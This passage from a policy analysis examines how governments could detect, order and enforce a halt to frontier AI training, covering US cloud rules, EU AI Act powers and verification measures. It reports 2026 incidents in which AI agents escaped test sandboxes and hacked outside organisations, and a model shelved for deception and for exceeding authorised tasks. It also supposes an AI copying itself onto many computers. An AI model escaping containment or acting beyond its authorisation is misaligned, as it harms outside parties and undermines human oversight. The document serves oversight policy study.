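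Ownership is easy to obscure, though. A company with five equal shareholders has no owner above 25%, so the provider would have to find out who exercises "substantial control", a term on which BIS was still asking for advice. A foreign developer could also rent through an American front company. The provider would still have to report the deal, since the duty covers transactions on behalf of a foreign person, but it would first have to discover that the company was acting for someone else. Resellers make customers harder to identify too, and BIS warned that foreign resellers might not track their customers' identities.

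Some commenters in 2021 thought identity checks would fail because malicious actors would know how to get round them. This argument is more convincing for hackers than for frontier developers. A hacker may need only one server for an afternoon, while a 29-day training run on 100,000 chips takes about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that run would cost $140 million, and few companies have that many chips to rent. Evasion on that scale is possible, but it would involve a lot of money and many people.

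A customer would avoid the scheme by renting from a foreign company that does not resell American services. A customer might also avoid it by renting from an American provider's foreign subsidiary, which BIS does not count as an American provider.

### Objections to the proposal

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group for hosting and cloud companies, strongly opposed the proposal. i2Coalition (2024) expressed "grave concerns" about harm to companies across the industry and to the privacy of internet users worldwide. It also said the rule had "a number of fatal flaws" and thought it would end up harming national security.

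An agency normally answers comments when it issues a final rule, so the coalition has had no direct reply. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had responded to similar complaints from 2021 in the proposal itself. To address cost, the proposal would let each provider design a programme to suit its size and risks. It would also offer providers with an approved anti-abuse programme an exemption from the identity checks, though they would still have to report training runs. To address privacy, it would require providers to let only staff who needed the records see them. Some companies had warned that special measures would drive foreign customers to foreign clouds. BIS answered that the Secretary would have to consider whether a measure put American providers at a significant competitive disadvantage.

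These replies do not fully answer the privacy objection. Providers would have to collect information from all prospective customers, including people who wanted a small server for a hobby, to work out which ones were foreign. That may make sense for catching hackers, who use small servers, but it is far more than a government needs to find large training runs. A rule limited to rentals of several thousand advanced chips would affect very few people.

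Other critics supported the aim. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, agreed that foreign hackers should not be able to exploit American clouds, but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that flaws in the proposed solutions would make them ineffective. Feldgoise and Dohmen called customer identification an important step despite its limitations, but wanted BIS to delay the AI monitoring until allied countries had agreed to adopt complementary rules. Delaying it makes sense if customers can easily move, and a foreign developer that dislikes American reporting has an obvious reason to rent elsewhere. But it would leave the government without the reports during the negotiations.

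### The proposal's status and the AI diffusion rule

The proposal is still not in force. FR Tracker, a website that follows federal rulemaking, lists no matching final rule, and it is unclear whether the Commerce Department intends to finish the proposal. The reports on AI training were based on Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked in January 2025, so that part would need a new legal basis. The identity checks and special measures come mainly from Trump's own 2021 order, so the department could complete them without a new one.

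A second Biden-era scheme also failed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published five days before Biden left office, would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. According to the law firm King & Spalding, companies could have obtained special authorisations to build data centres abroad, subject to strict security standards and quotas. The rule would also have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The quotas and standards would have let the US government set conditions on cloud companies' overseas expansion, and the government would presumably have needed to know how many chips each company had in each country.

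After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. The rescission removes most of the rule, including the control on model weights, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

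### New limits on remote access to chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which ended the diffusion rule, also introduced a control on rented computing. It took effect on 19 November and targets Chinese companies that are barred from buying certain chips but rent them abroad. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that sells computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. American authorities also suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

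In January 2026, BIS had already begun to consider exports of some advanced chips to China case by case. If a buyer plans to rent the chips out, the exporter must identify the intended remote users in certain countries, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The November rule also covers data centres outside China. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any that will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or with a parent there. A data centre that later takes on such customers needs a licence then. Those already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or face future export restrictions.

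Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP and over ten years to perform 10^26.

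Such a low threshold makes splitting much harder. To rent 100,000 chips without any data centre needing a licence, a Chinese developer would have to spread them over about 130 sites, and the rule treats sites as one if their operators network them to work together. Switching clouds every ten days would not help either, because the rule measures the computing power a data centre supplies rather than the number of calculations a customer completes.

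| | Cloud proposal of 2024 | Remote-access rule of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Not in force | In force |
| Providers | American cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Overseas data centres that use advanced chips under US export controls |
| Customers | All foreign persons | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other embargoed countries |
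| Trigger | Opening an account; training a large model | Supplying computing power above the threshold |
| Way to cut off access | Ban on accounts after a finding of malicious cyber activity | Refusal of a licence; later restrictions on chip exports |

The new rule gives the government a reason to learn who uses large overseas data centres, and a way to refuse those users. If a data centre operator ignores the rule, enforcement is slower, because BIS can deny the operator more chips but cannot switch off the ones it has. The rule also exempts the recommender systems of online shops and social media companies, so an operator could claim that a Chinese customer was using its chips for those. The rule does not seem to apply to a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because those chips never leave the United States.

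The Remote Access Security Act, a bill from Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, could close that last gap by extending export controls to remote access. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but it has not become law, and senators are considering several bills of their own on China's access to chips. If it became law, the Commerce Department could treat renting a chip to a foreign customer much like selling one, without having to show that the customer was a hacker.

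Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026. It would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, but would not require them to (IANS, *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*, 2026). A provider could therefore choose not to report a large customer to avoid losing its business.

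## The legal power to order a stop

A government can know that a training run is under way, and even which building it is in, without having any right to end it. Debates about AI law often run together four things:

- a duty to report a model or a training run
- a fine for failing to report
- a power to keep a model off a market
- a power to forbid training

Suppose the 145-day run from the earlier examples starts in Texas, and the company plans to sell the model worldwide. A duty to report lets officials know about the run, and the threat of a fine gives the company a reason to report honestly. Once the company has reported, it has complied with the law and can continue training. If the EU then bars the model from its market, the company loses its European customers, but it can still finish the run, sell the model in America and use it in-house. To end the run, officials need legal power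 over training itself.

The EU can require developers to report, fine them and restrict their models on its market, but lawyers disagree about whether it has any power over training. California requires incident reports and can impose fines of up to $1 million, but SB 53 lets no official block a release or a training run. No US federal law written for American frontier developers imposes a reporting duty or fines, or gives officials power over release or training, though a president could try to adapt older powers.

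### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The European Commission's formal powers over providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The mildest is a request for information. *Article 91* lets the Commission ask for a provider's technical documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. Such a request could provide several details missing from an Article 52 notice, such as where the cluster is and when the run will end, as long as the Commission could connect the questions to the provider's duties under the Act.

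The AI Office can also examine a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Under the European Commission's *Article 92* text, it must first consult the Board, which represents the member states. It can evaluate a model only if the provider's information was not enough to assess compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk at the level of the whole Union. Access can include source code. Article 92 does not create an approval step, so a provider can put its model on sale without waiting for an evaluation, although The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* describes the Office's power as one to evaluate models before they are released in the region.

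*Article 93* gives the European Commission the strongest powers. The Commission may request that a provider meet its basic duties, such as documentation, take "mitigation measures" against a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request mitigation only after an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". A restriction or recall has no such precondition and need only be "necessary and appropriate". On paper, the Commission therefore has to do more before requesting mitigation than before requesting a recall, although it would presumably find a recall harder to defend in court.

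A provider can also avoid a request by offering commitments to mitigate a systemic risk. The Commission can then make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. Commitments may be the Commission's quickest way to secure a pause in training. A company under pressure could promise to suspend a training run until outside experts had tested the latest copy of the model, and the Commission would not have to prove that it could have ordered the suspension.

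The Act calls its measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses one. The European Commission's *Article 101* text sets one ceiling, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act's rules, failing to supply correct information, refusing a measure, or refusing access to a model. A company that hides a training run from the Commission therefore risks the same maximum fine as one that refuses a recall. Christoph describes a lower maximum of 1% of annual turnover or €7.5 million for ignoring an information request or denying access to a model, but Article 101 has no such tier.

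For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion. The maximum fine is much lower for companies with little revenue, at €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with €50 million in sales and €500 million to spend on a training run would therefore risk a fine equal to 3% of its training budget, which its investors might consider tolerable.

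Before fining a provider, the Commission must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments only in a sentence about how to set the amount. Such payments normally accumulate for as long as a company disobeys, but the article gives no daily rate, so it is unclear whether the Commission could charge a company for every day it kept training.

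### Whether mitigation could include a pause

Article 93 does not define "mitigation measures" or limit them to models already on sale. The Commission confirmed to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duty to mitigate systemic risks already applies during pre-training. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission counts loss of control among those risks. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that the measures might include cutting off a model's internet access until its provider had fixed a safety problem. If the Commission can require that, requiring a provider to stop updating the model's weights until someone has tested them seems a small extension.

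The voluntary Code of Practice similarly commits signatories to proceed with development only if they find the systemic risks acceptable (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). During a training run, the Commission could ask a signatory to explain that finding. But the company makes the finding itself, using risk tiers it defined, and Meta has not signed the Code.

Even if a pause counts as mitigation, the Commission needs an evaluation before it can request one. In the earlier example, a company discovers a biological weapons danger on day 20 of a 145-day run. If it tells the AI Office the same day, consulting the Board and getting access might take two weeks, testing the saved copy of the model four weeks, and agreeing on and sending a request another two. The request would then arrive on day 76, when the cluster has done 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, just over half the run. By then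 the company would also have eight more weeks of saved copies, each probably more capable than the one the experts tested.

The Commission could skip the evaluation and fine the provider for breaching its duty to mitigate the risk. But a fine would not oblige the provider to stop, and the Commission could impose one only after a hearing.

### The exemptions for research and unreleased models

A company that wanted to resist a request to pause would probably start with Article 2(8), which exempts from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Recital 25, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, confirms that the exemption covers research aimed at a product. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the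 market. Read literally, this definition may not cover an unfinished model.

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception and loss of control in AI, summarises Article 2(8) as leaving planning, pre-training and post-training outside the Act. In the memorandum behind that summary, Apollo researcher Pistillo is more cautious, writing that it remains unclear which activities before deployment are exempt and that the exemption might cover all three stages or only some.

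The broad reading of Article 2(8), under which the Act does not apply at all before release, is hard to reconcile with Article 52, which requires notice of models still in training. The provisions are consistent if the duties to notify and to manage risk start as soon as a provider intends to sell the model, while the research behind it remains exempt from the Act's other rules. But Article 2(8) does not draw that line, and a company with several hundred million dollars invested in a training run would have a strong reason to ask the Court of Justice where it is.

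Article 2(6) separately exempts models that a developer builds and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. This exemption has no time limit, so it can cover a model that its developer uses for years. Pistillo thinks it is narrow, because a model that will also become a product is not solely for research. Pistillo interprets "scientific" by comparison with the EU's chemicals law, which treats research as scientific if it happens under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. On that comparison, a small model that researchers train to misbehave to study the result would be exempt, but research on making the next product more capable would not.

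Pistillo admits that scale is a doubtful test, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and nobody would call it product development. The difficult case for a halt is a very large model that a company builds only to automate its own AI research, which the company might call scientific research. On Pistillo's reading, the Commission could answer that the purpose is a better product, but neither side could be sure without a judgment from the court.

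A company may also bring a model under the Act by using it in-house. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, and Pistillo argues that this includes systems for the provider's own staff. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, so on this view the Act could apply to a model half a year before its release. The recital excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A system for the provider's own use must also be put into service in the Union, so a laboratory whose San Francisco staff were the only users of a model might avoid the Act, unless it sent the model's output to colleagues in Europe.

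All of this matters more at the start of a training run than at its end. In its early weeks, a run produces nothing that staff would want to use, so the argument from internal use does not help the Commission. Later, the company may start using intermediate copies of the model, which would strengthen the legal case for intervening, but by then less of the run would be left to stop.

### The 2026 break-outs

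The dispute became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July, two days before its powers began. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a security test, partly by guessing login details that it took to be within the test's scope.

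According to Soares, the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers by 21 September. The requests covered how companies secure their models, allow outside testing and monitor models after release. Soares also reports that the Commission had admitted that OpenAI never filed a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission evidently believes at least some escapes from testing fall under the Act.

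In October the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about their incidents. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told the Act's scientific panel that the requests covered, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. She said in Dublin on 14 October that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules".

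Lawyers immediately questioned the Commission's authority. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, quotes Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry: "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity." Scannell thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put an agent into service when the agent had escaped. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, similarly told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built on concepts such as placing a product on the market, which are hard to apply to an unreleased model that breaks into a real company.

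The Commission compares the escapes to a virus leaking from a laboratory. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, and that the Hugging Face hack met that condition. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the hack affected customers in the EU. Article 2(8) may help the Commission, because the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic could answer that they had not meant to test anything in the real world.

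The Commission has a reasonable case for acting on escapes, since it would be strange for a law on risky products to ignore a model that had already harmed people in its market. But its position greatly limits when it would order a halt. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said. A dangerous model that stays inside its data centre has not affected the market, so on this account the Commission would leave it alone. This seems to conflict with the Commission's statement that providers' duties begin with pre-training. The two statements are consistent only if a provider can break its duties during training without the Commission acting until something goes wrong outside.

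On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission takes this view and the court agrees, the decision would establish that providers owe duties for their conduct inside the laboratory, which would affect other companies too. The Commission said it had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

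### Months of procedure and weeks of training

To compare the procedure's timeline in this case with that of a training run, suppose a company had started the 145-day run on the day the powers took effect.

| Date in 2026 | Stage of the EU cases | Compute done | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August | Enforcement powers begin | 0 | 0% |
| 21 September | First general requests for information are out | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 35% |
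| 14 October | Virkkunen speaks in Dublin; requests to OpenAI and Anthropic become public | 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 50% |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations may open | 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 86% |
| 25 December | Investigations possibly open | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 100% |

A 29-day run begun on the same day would have ended on 31 August, before the Commission had sent any of these requests. Opening an investigation is also an early step, followed by preliminary findings, a hearing and a decision.

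The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Commission, which was looking into past incidents and had no run to stop. Articles 91 to 93 set no minimum waiting times, so in an emergency it could give a company two days to answer, but its habits suggest a slower pace. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission FAQ answer, calls informal compliance dialogues the Commission's "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Christoph looks for a precedent in the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's duties taking effect, and against several other platforms later, but none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year.

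The AI Office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced a scientific panel of 60 independent experts that the Office can call on, and the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. But outside experts with other jobs would struggle to test an intermediate copy in two weeks, particularly if several companies had runs under way.

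The Commission's experience with Anthropic's Mythos model shows why the right to demand access matters. The Commission sought access for months before the company agreed in June 2026, The Next Web reports. It can now set a deadline and fine a company that misses it. But it would still have to consider how the US would respond. President Trump threatened the EU with substantial tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under another law, and an order to stop an American company's training run would be far more provocative.

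Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office has the legal powers and needs political backing, resources and expertise to use them. He may well be right about the break-outs, but he described restriction and recall as measures against models "placed on the EU market". More staff would not settle whether the Office has the legal power to intervene when a model is still in training.

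### Emergency, export and defence powers in the United States

Most of the largest training runs take place in the United States, where no federal statute expressly lets an official forbid one. A president who wanted to stop an American company's run would have to rely on a law Congress wrote for another purpose.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which also underlies the cloud proposal, has the broadest language. Once the president has declared an emergency, the government can block transactions and prohibit the use of property. But the threat must come wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States, and a foreign country or national must have an interest in the property. A Chinese company renting 100,000 chips in Virginia would probably meet both conditions, but it is not clear that Anthropic, training on Amazon's machines in Indiana, would meet either.

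The government could argue that foreign spies might steal the model weights, and that a foreign investor's stake in a developer is a foreign interest in the developer's property. The second argument has some support in the statute, which refers to "any interest". But a court would have to accept that a minority shareholding puts an American company's whole research programme under a law about foreign threats.

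Export controls work faster. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control technology that leaves the country or reaches a foreign person, including a foreign engineer working in California. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in 2022 when it restricted Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China. It used export controls again in June 2026, in the order that barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models.

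A similar order could bar foreign nationals from accessing the weights and code of a model in training. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in June, but a developer knows which of its engineers are foreign nationals and could take them off the project and continue with Americans. Losing a large part of the team might slow a training run badly or interrupt it for a while. Such an order is probably the closest thing to a stop that the government could impose within days, but the disruption would end once the company had reorganised its staff.

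The government could use the Defense Production Act to interrupt training by redirecting the hardware. Besides giving defence contracts priority, the Act lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. If the government ordered Amazon to give a cluster to a defence project, any training run on that cluster would have to stop. The developer could resume from its last saved copy on another cluster, because the order would not forbid the training itself. The government would also need a real defence use for the machines, or a judge might see the order as a pretext. This power lapses along with the survey power if Congress does not renew the Act.

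A president could also assert that national security requires a stop. President Truman made a similar claim in 1952, during the Korean War, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he could not do so without authority from Congress. Bullock's defence of the Defense Production Act would not help a president much here, because it concerned collecting information, which is far less intrusive than closing a data centre.

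Even an order with a doubtful legal basis might work for a time. Anthropic complied with the June order although the government did not state its legal basis, and a company that depends on federal contracts and export licences has good reason to obey first and sue later. A few weeks of compliance would seriously interrupt a 29-day training run, but a halt meant to last years would need a legal basis that survives in court.

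### Requests and voluntary stops

A government that lacks the power to order a stop can still ask for one. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, the agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with it. Both companies had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet and had told the government about them before the public.

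The conditions were good for a request because the companies were already cooperating, the danger was concrete, and the agency wanted to pause one line of research, not model training. Yet the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks. They may have agreed to more in private. But a request leaves the decision to the companies, and if they had refused, the agency would have needed some other authority to make them stop.

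Companies also stop voluntarily. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI sacrificed a product launch in a fiercely competitive market, and it could act on its own test results without first satisfying a regulator or a court.

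OpenAI's decision applied only to release, however. The company had already trained the model, and it kept the weights, continued development and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Other developers did not have to slow down. OpenAI also chose the standard, ran the tests and could have reversed the decision at any time. If a government relied on companies to stop themselves, a developer would stop only when it agreed that its model was dangerous.

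### Proposals for a power to block training

Some AI company leaders now want the government to have the power to order a stop, which it lacks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for a slowdown so that safety research could catch up. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the idea. Soares reports that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised to bring the leading laboratories together to discuss it. A Commission spokesperson, asked whether Europe needed new rules, said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

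Amodei made a more specific proposal in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. It would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, so the government could stop only particular training runs.

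The parts of this plan depend on each other. The EU's experience suggests that a power to block training is of little use to officials who learn about a danger three months late. Evaluators inside a laboratory could test intermediate copies during a run without having to negotiate for access. The wait would give the government two or three months to examine a new model before the model sped up work on its successor. The Commission took longer than that to get from its first powers to the prospect of an investigation, so an American regulator would need to be considerably quicker.

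David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg*. The charge is that large companies favour rules they can afford and their smaller rivals cannot. Anthropic does have an interest in such rules, since mandatory assessments and resident evaluators would burden a start-up more than a company with billions in revenue. The criticism is weaker against the power to block training, which would first affect the companies training the most capable models, including Anthropic. Much would depend on who used the power and how independent they were of those companies.

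The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, along with systems that have certain listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Officials would not have to show that a particular training run was dangerous, because the work itself would be illegal. That would avoid much of the delay in the European procedure, but the ban's reach would depend heavily on how the Act defines the prohibited systems.

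The libertarian magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that, under those definitions, the bill would make existing systems illegal. If the precursor traits do describe models that a billion people already use, the bill would be very hard to pass and harder to enforce. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That ban would not affect most current products, but AI already writes much of the leading laboratories' code, so legislators would have to decide how much help from a model makes ordinary engineering count as prohibited self-improvement.

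In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech. His statement has no legal effect, since only the president can declare an emergency under the economic powers law. Congress could take a more modest step, such as passing the FRONTIER Act, which would create a power to suspend a model's development. Any such bill would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, and Trump has rejected licensing for new models.

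## Carrying out a stop and checking that it holds

Even if Congress let an official end any training run in the United States, someone would still have to find the chips, shut down the job, keep the developer from resuming it on other machines, and guard the weights already produced. For the halt to last, rival countries would also have to believe it was real.

The closest thing so far to a rehearsal for a halt is the June 2026 export-control order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all users. Amazon's cloud unit, which helped carry out the withdrawal, said late on 12 June that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Anthropic still had the weights, so it could restore access later. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week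 government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that global access to one of the models, Fable 5, had been restored by 1 July.

The order was probably a private letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). A rival government could have confirmed from any computer that the public had lost access to the models, but it could not have told whether Anthropic's own staff were still using them or training a successor.

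### Which measures are ready

Barnett and colleagues grade the 35 measures in their catalogue by technological readiness. They rate 15 high, meaning that no technological hurdle remains; 12 medium, meaning that real-world use would take significant effort; and eight low, meaning that not even a working prototype exists. The table groups some of the measures by task.

| Task | High | Medium | Low |
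|---|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Tracking shipments; inspecting data centres | Gathering chips in registered data centres | Location tracking built into chips |
| Stop the workload | Restrictions at the level of the data centre | Deciding which data centres to monitor | Workload limits in hardware or software |
| Prevent a restart | Whistleblowers; espionage; tracking key researchers | Restricting chipmaking equipment | Monitoring consumer computers |
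| Guard the weights | Limits on releasing open models | Protecting weights from theft | Models that run only on particular hardware |
| Convince rivals | Mandatory capability reporting; continuous monitoring of data centres | Auditors inside developers | Automated auditors |

The obstacles to collecting reports and tracing chip sales are therefore not technical. Grades are low for most measures that would let a government act remotely or selectively, for example by blocking a training job while the same chips keep answering users' questions. A government that had to act this month could close a data center much more easily than it could police what the chips inside are used for.

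The grades, which Barnett and colleagues call preliminary, cover only technology. Inspecting a rival's military data centre, for example, needs no new technology, but it does need the rival's consent. The high grade for restrictions at data centres covers chip kill switches, limits on the connections between chips, and the sorting of workloads by outside measurements. It seems generous for the last of these, because *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists unsolved technical problems with using sensors to check what chips are doing.

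### Finding the chips and stopping the job

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues for concentrating on computing power because frontier developers cannot do without it and its large-scale use is detectable. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe how a coalition of states might find AI chips. The states would combine sales records and mandatory reports with satellite images, electricity data, tips from employees, intelligence work and short-notice inspections.

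Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, so a search would quickly find the bulk of it. Barnett expects more trouble with smuggled chips, which leave no sales records, and with chips at military sites. New chips are easier to track because a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones.

Once officials have found the site, they could carry out a stop through the developer, the cloud company, the building's operator or the electricity company. Cutting the power depends least on the developer's cooperation, but it is also the least selective method.

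Barnett and colleagues think it would be relatively easy to shut down an AI system that exists only in data centres. If a system had copied itself onto large numbers of personal computers, governments might have to consider shutting down parts of the electrical grid or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses. Barnett and colleagues do not know whether even these measures would work.

### Restarts and copied weights

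A developer can quickly move a stopped run to another site. Suppose the full saved state, which includes other data that the training process needs, takes up 10 terabytes, ten times as much as the weights of a top open model. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying it would take

(10^13 bytes × 8) ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or a little over two hours.

If a government closes only one cluster, a developer with another suitable cluster might lose less than a day, while one without would have to rent or build a replacement. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. Closing every large cluster to a developer could therefore delay it by several months.

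To prevent restarts, Scher and colleagues would ban any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the ban would affect many universities and small companies. Their draft treaty would also prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The prohibition starts at a tenth of the EU's reporting threshold and a hundredth of the American ones, so a government relying on existing reporting laws would not learn of many of the runs the treaty would ban.

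The weights still exist after a successful stop. If the developer agrees to delete them in front of foreign inspectors, the inspectors can watch the company wipe its drives but cannot confirm that no other copy exists. Barnett points out that ordinary training produces many copies, because developers run instances of a model on different hardware and save checkpoints throughout. Even with tamper-proof logs of every copy, someone might reconstruct the weights from physical traces that the chips give off, such as changes in their power use, and the developer would be in a better position to do this than any outside thief.

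Barnett concludes that if a developer has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments should at least monitor what the developer's chips do from then on. Monitoring may come too late if someone has already taken a copy of the weights. A copy taken early in the training run is a much smaller problem because the weights are of little use at that stage, which is a strong reason to want notice before training starts.

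### How thresholds lose their effect

Barnett cites efficiency improvements of a factor of 3 to 60 a year. If they continue, matching a model that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train today would take less than the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP after about a year and a half at the slowest rate, or five months at the fastest.

The same trend would eventually undermine the limit of 16 chips. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s running for a year perform

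16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 = 2 × 10^23 FLOP

This is 2,500 times less than the large run needs today. If efficiency kept improving at the same pace, the gap would close in about seven years at the slow end and in under two at the fast end, assuming the model fits in the memory of so few chips. Barnett expects that governments would have to restrict some AI research for a halt to last more than a few months.

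Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to lower the threshold. The panel could lower it whenever a new model reached a known level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. This would keep the threshold up to date but would not help officials find the smaller clusters that a lower threshold covers.

Developers are also learning to spread a training run over many sites. The EU and California count a model's total compute across all sites, so an honestly reported total would still exceed their thresholds. But the American cluster reports would leave out ten distant sites of 20,000 chips each, because each site would fall below the speed threshold for reporting. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet companies to look for the data traffic from such a run. A competent adversary might disguise that traffic.

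### Convincing rival states

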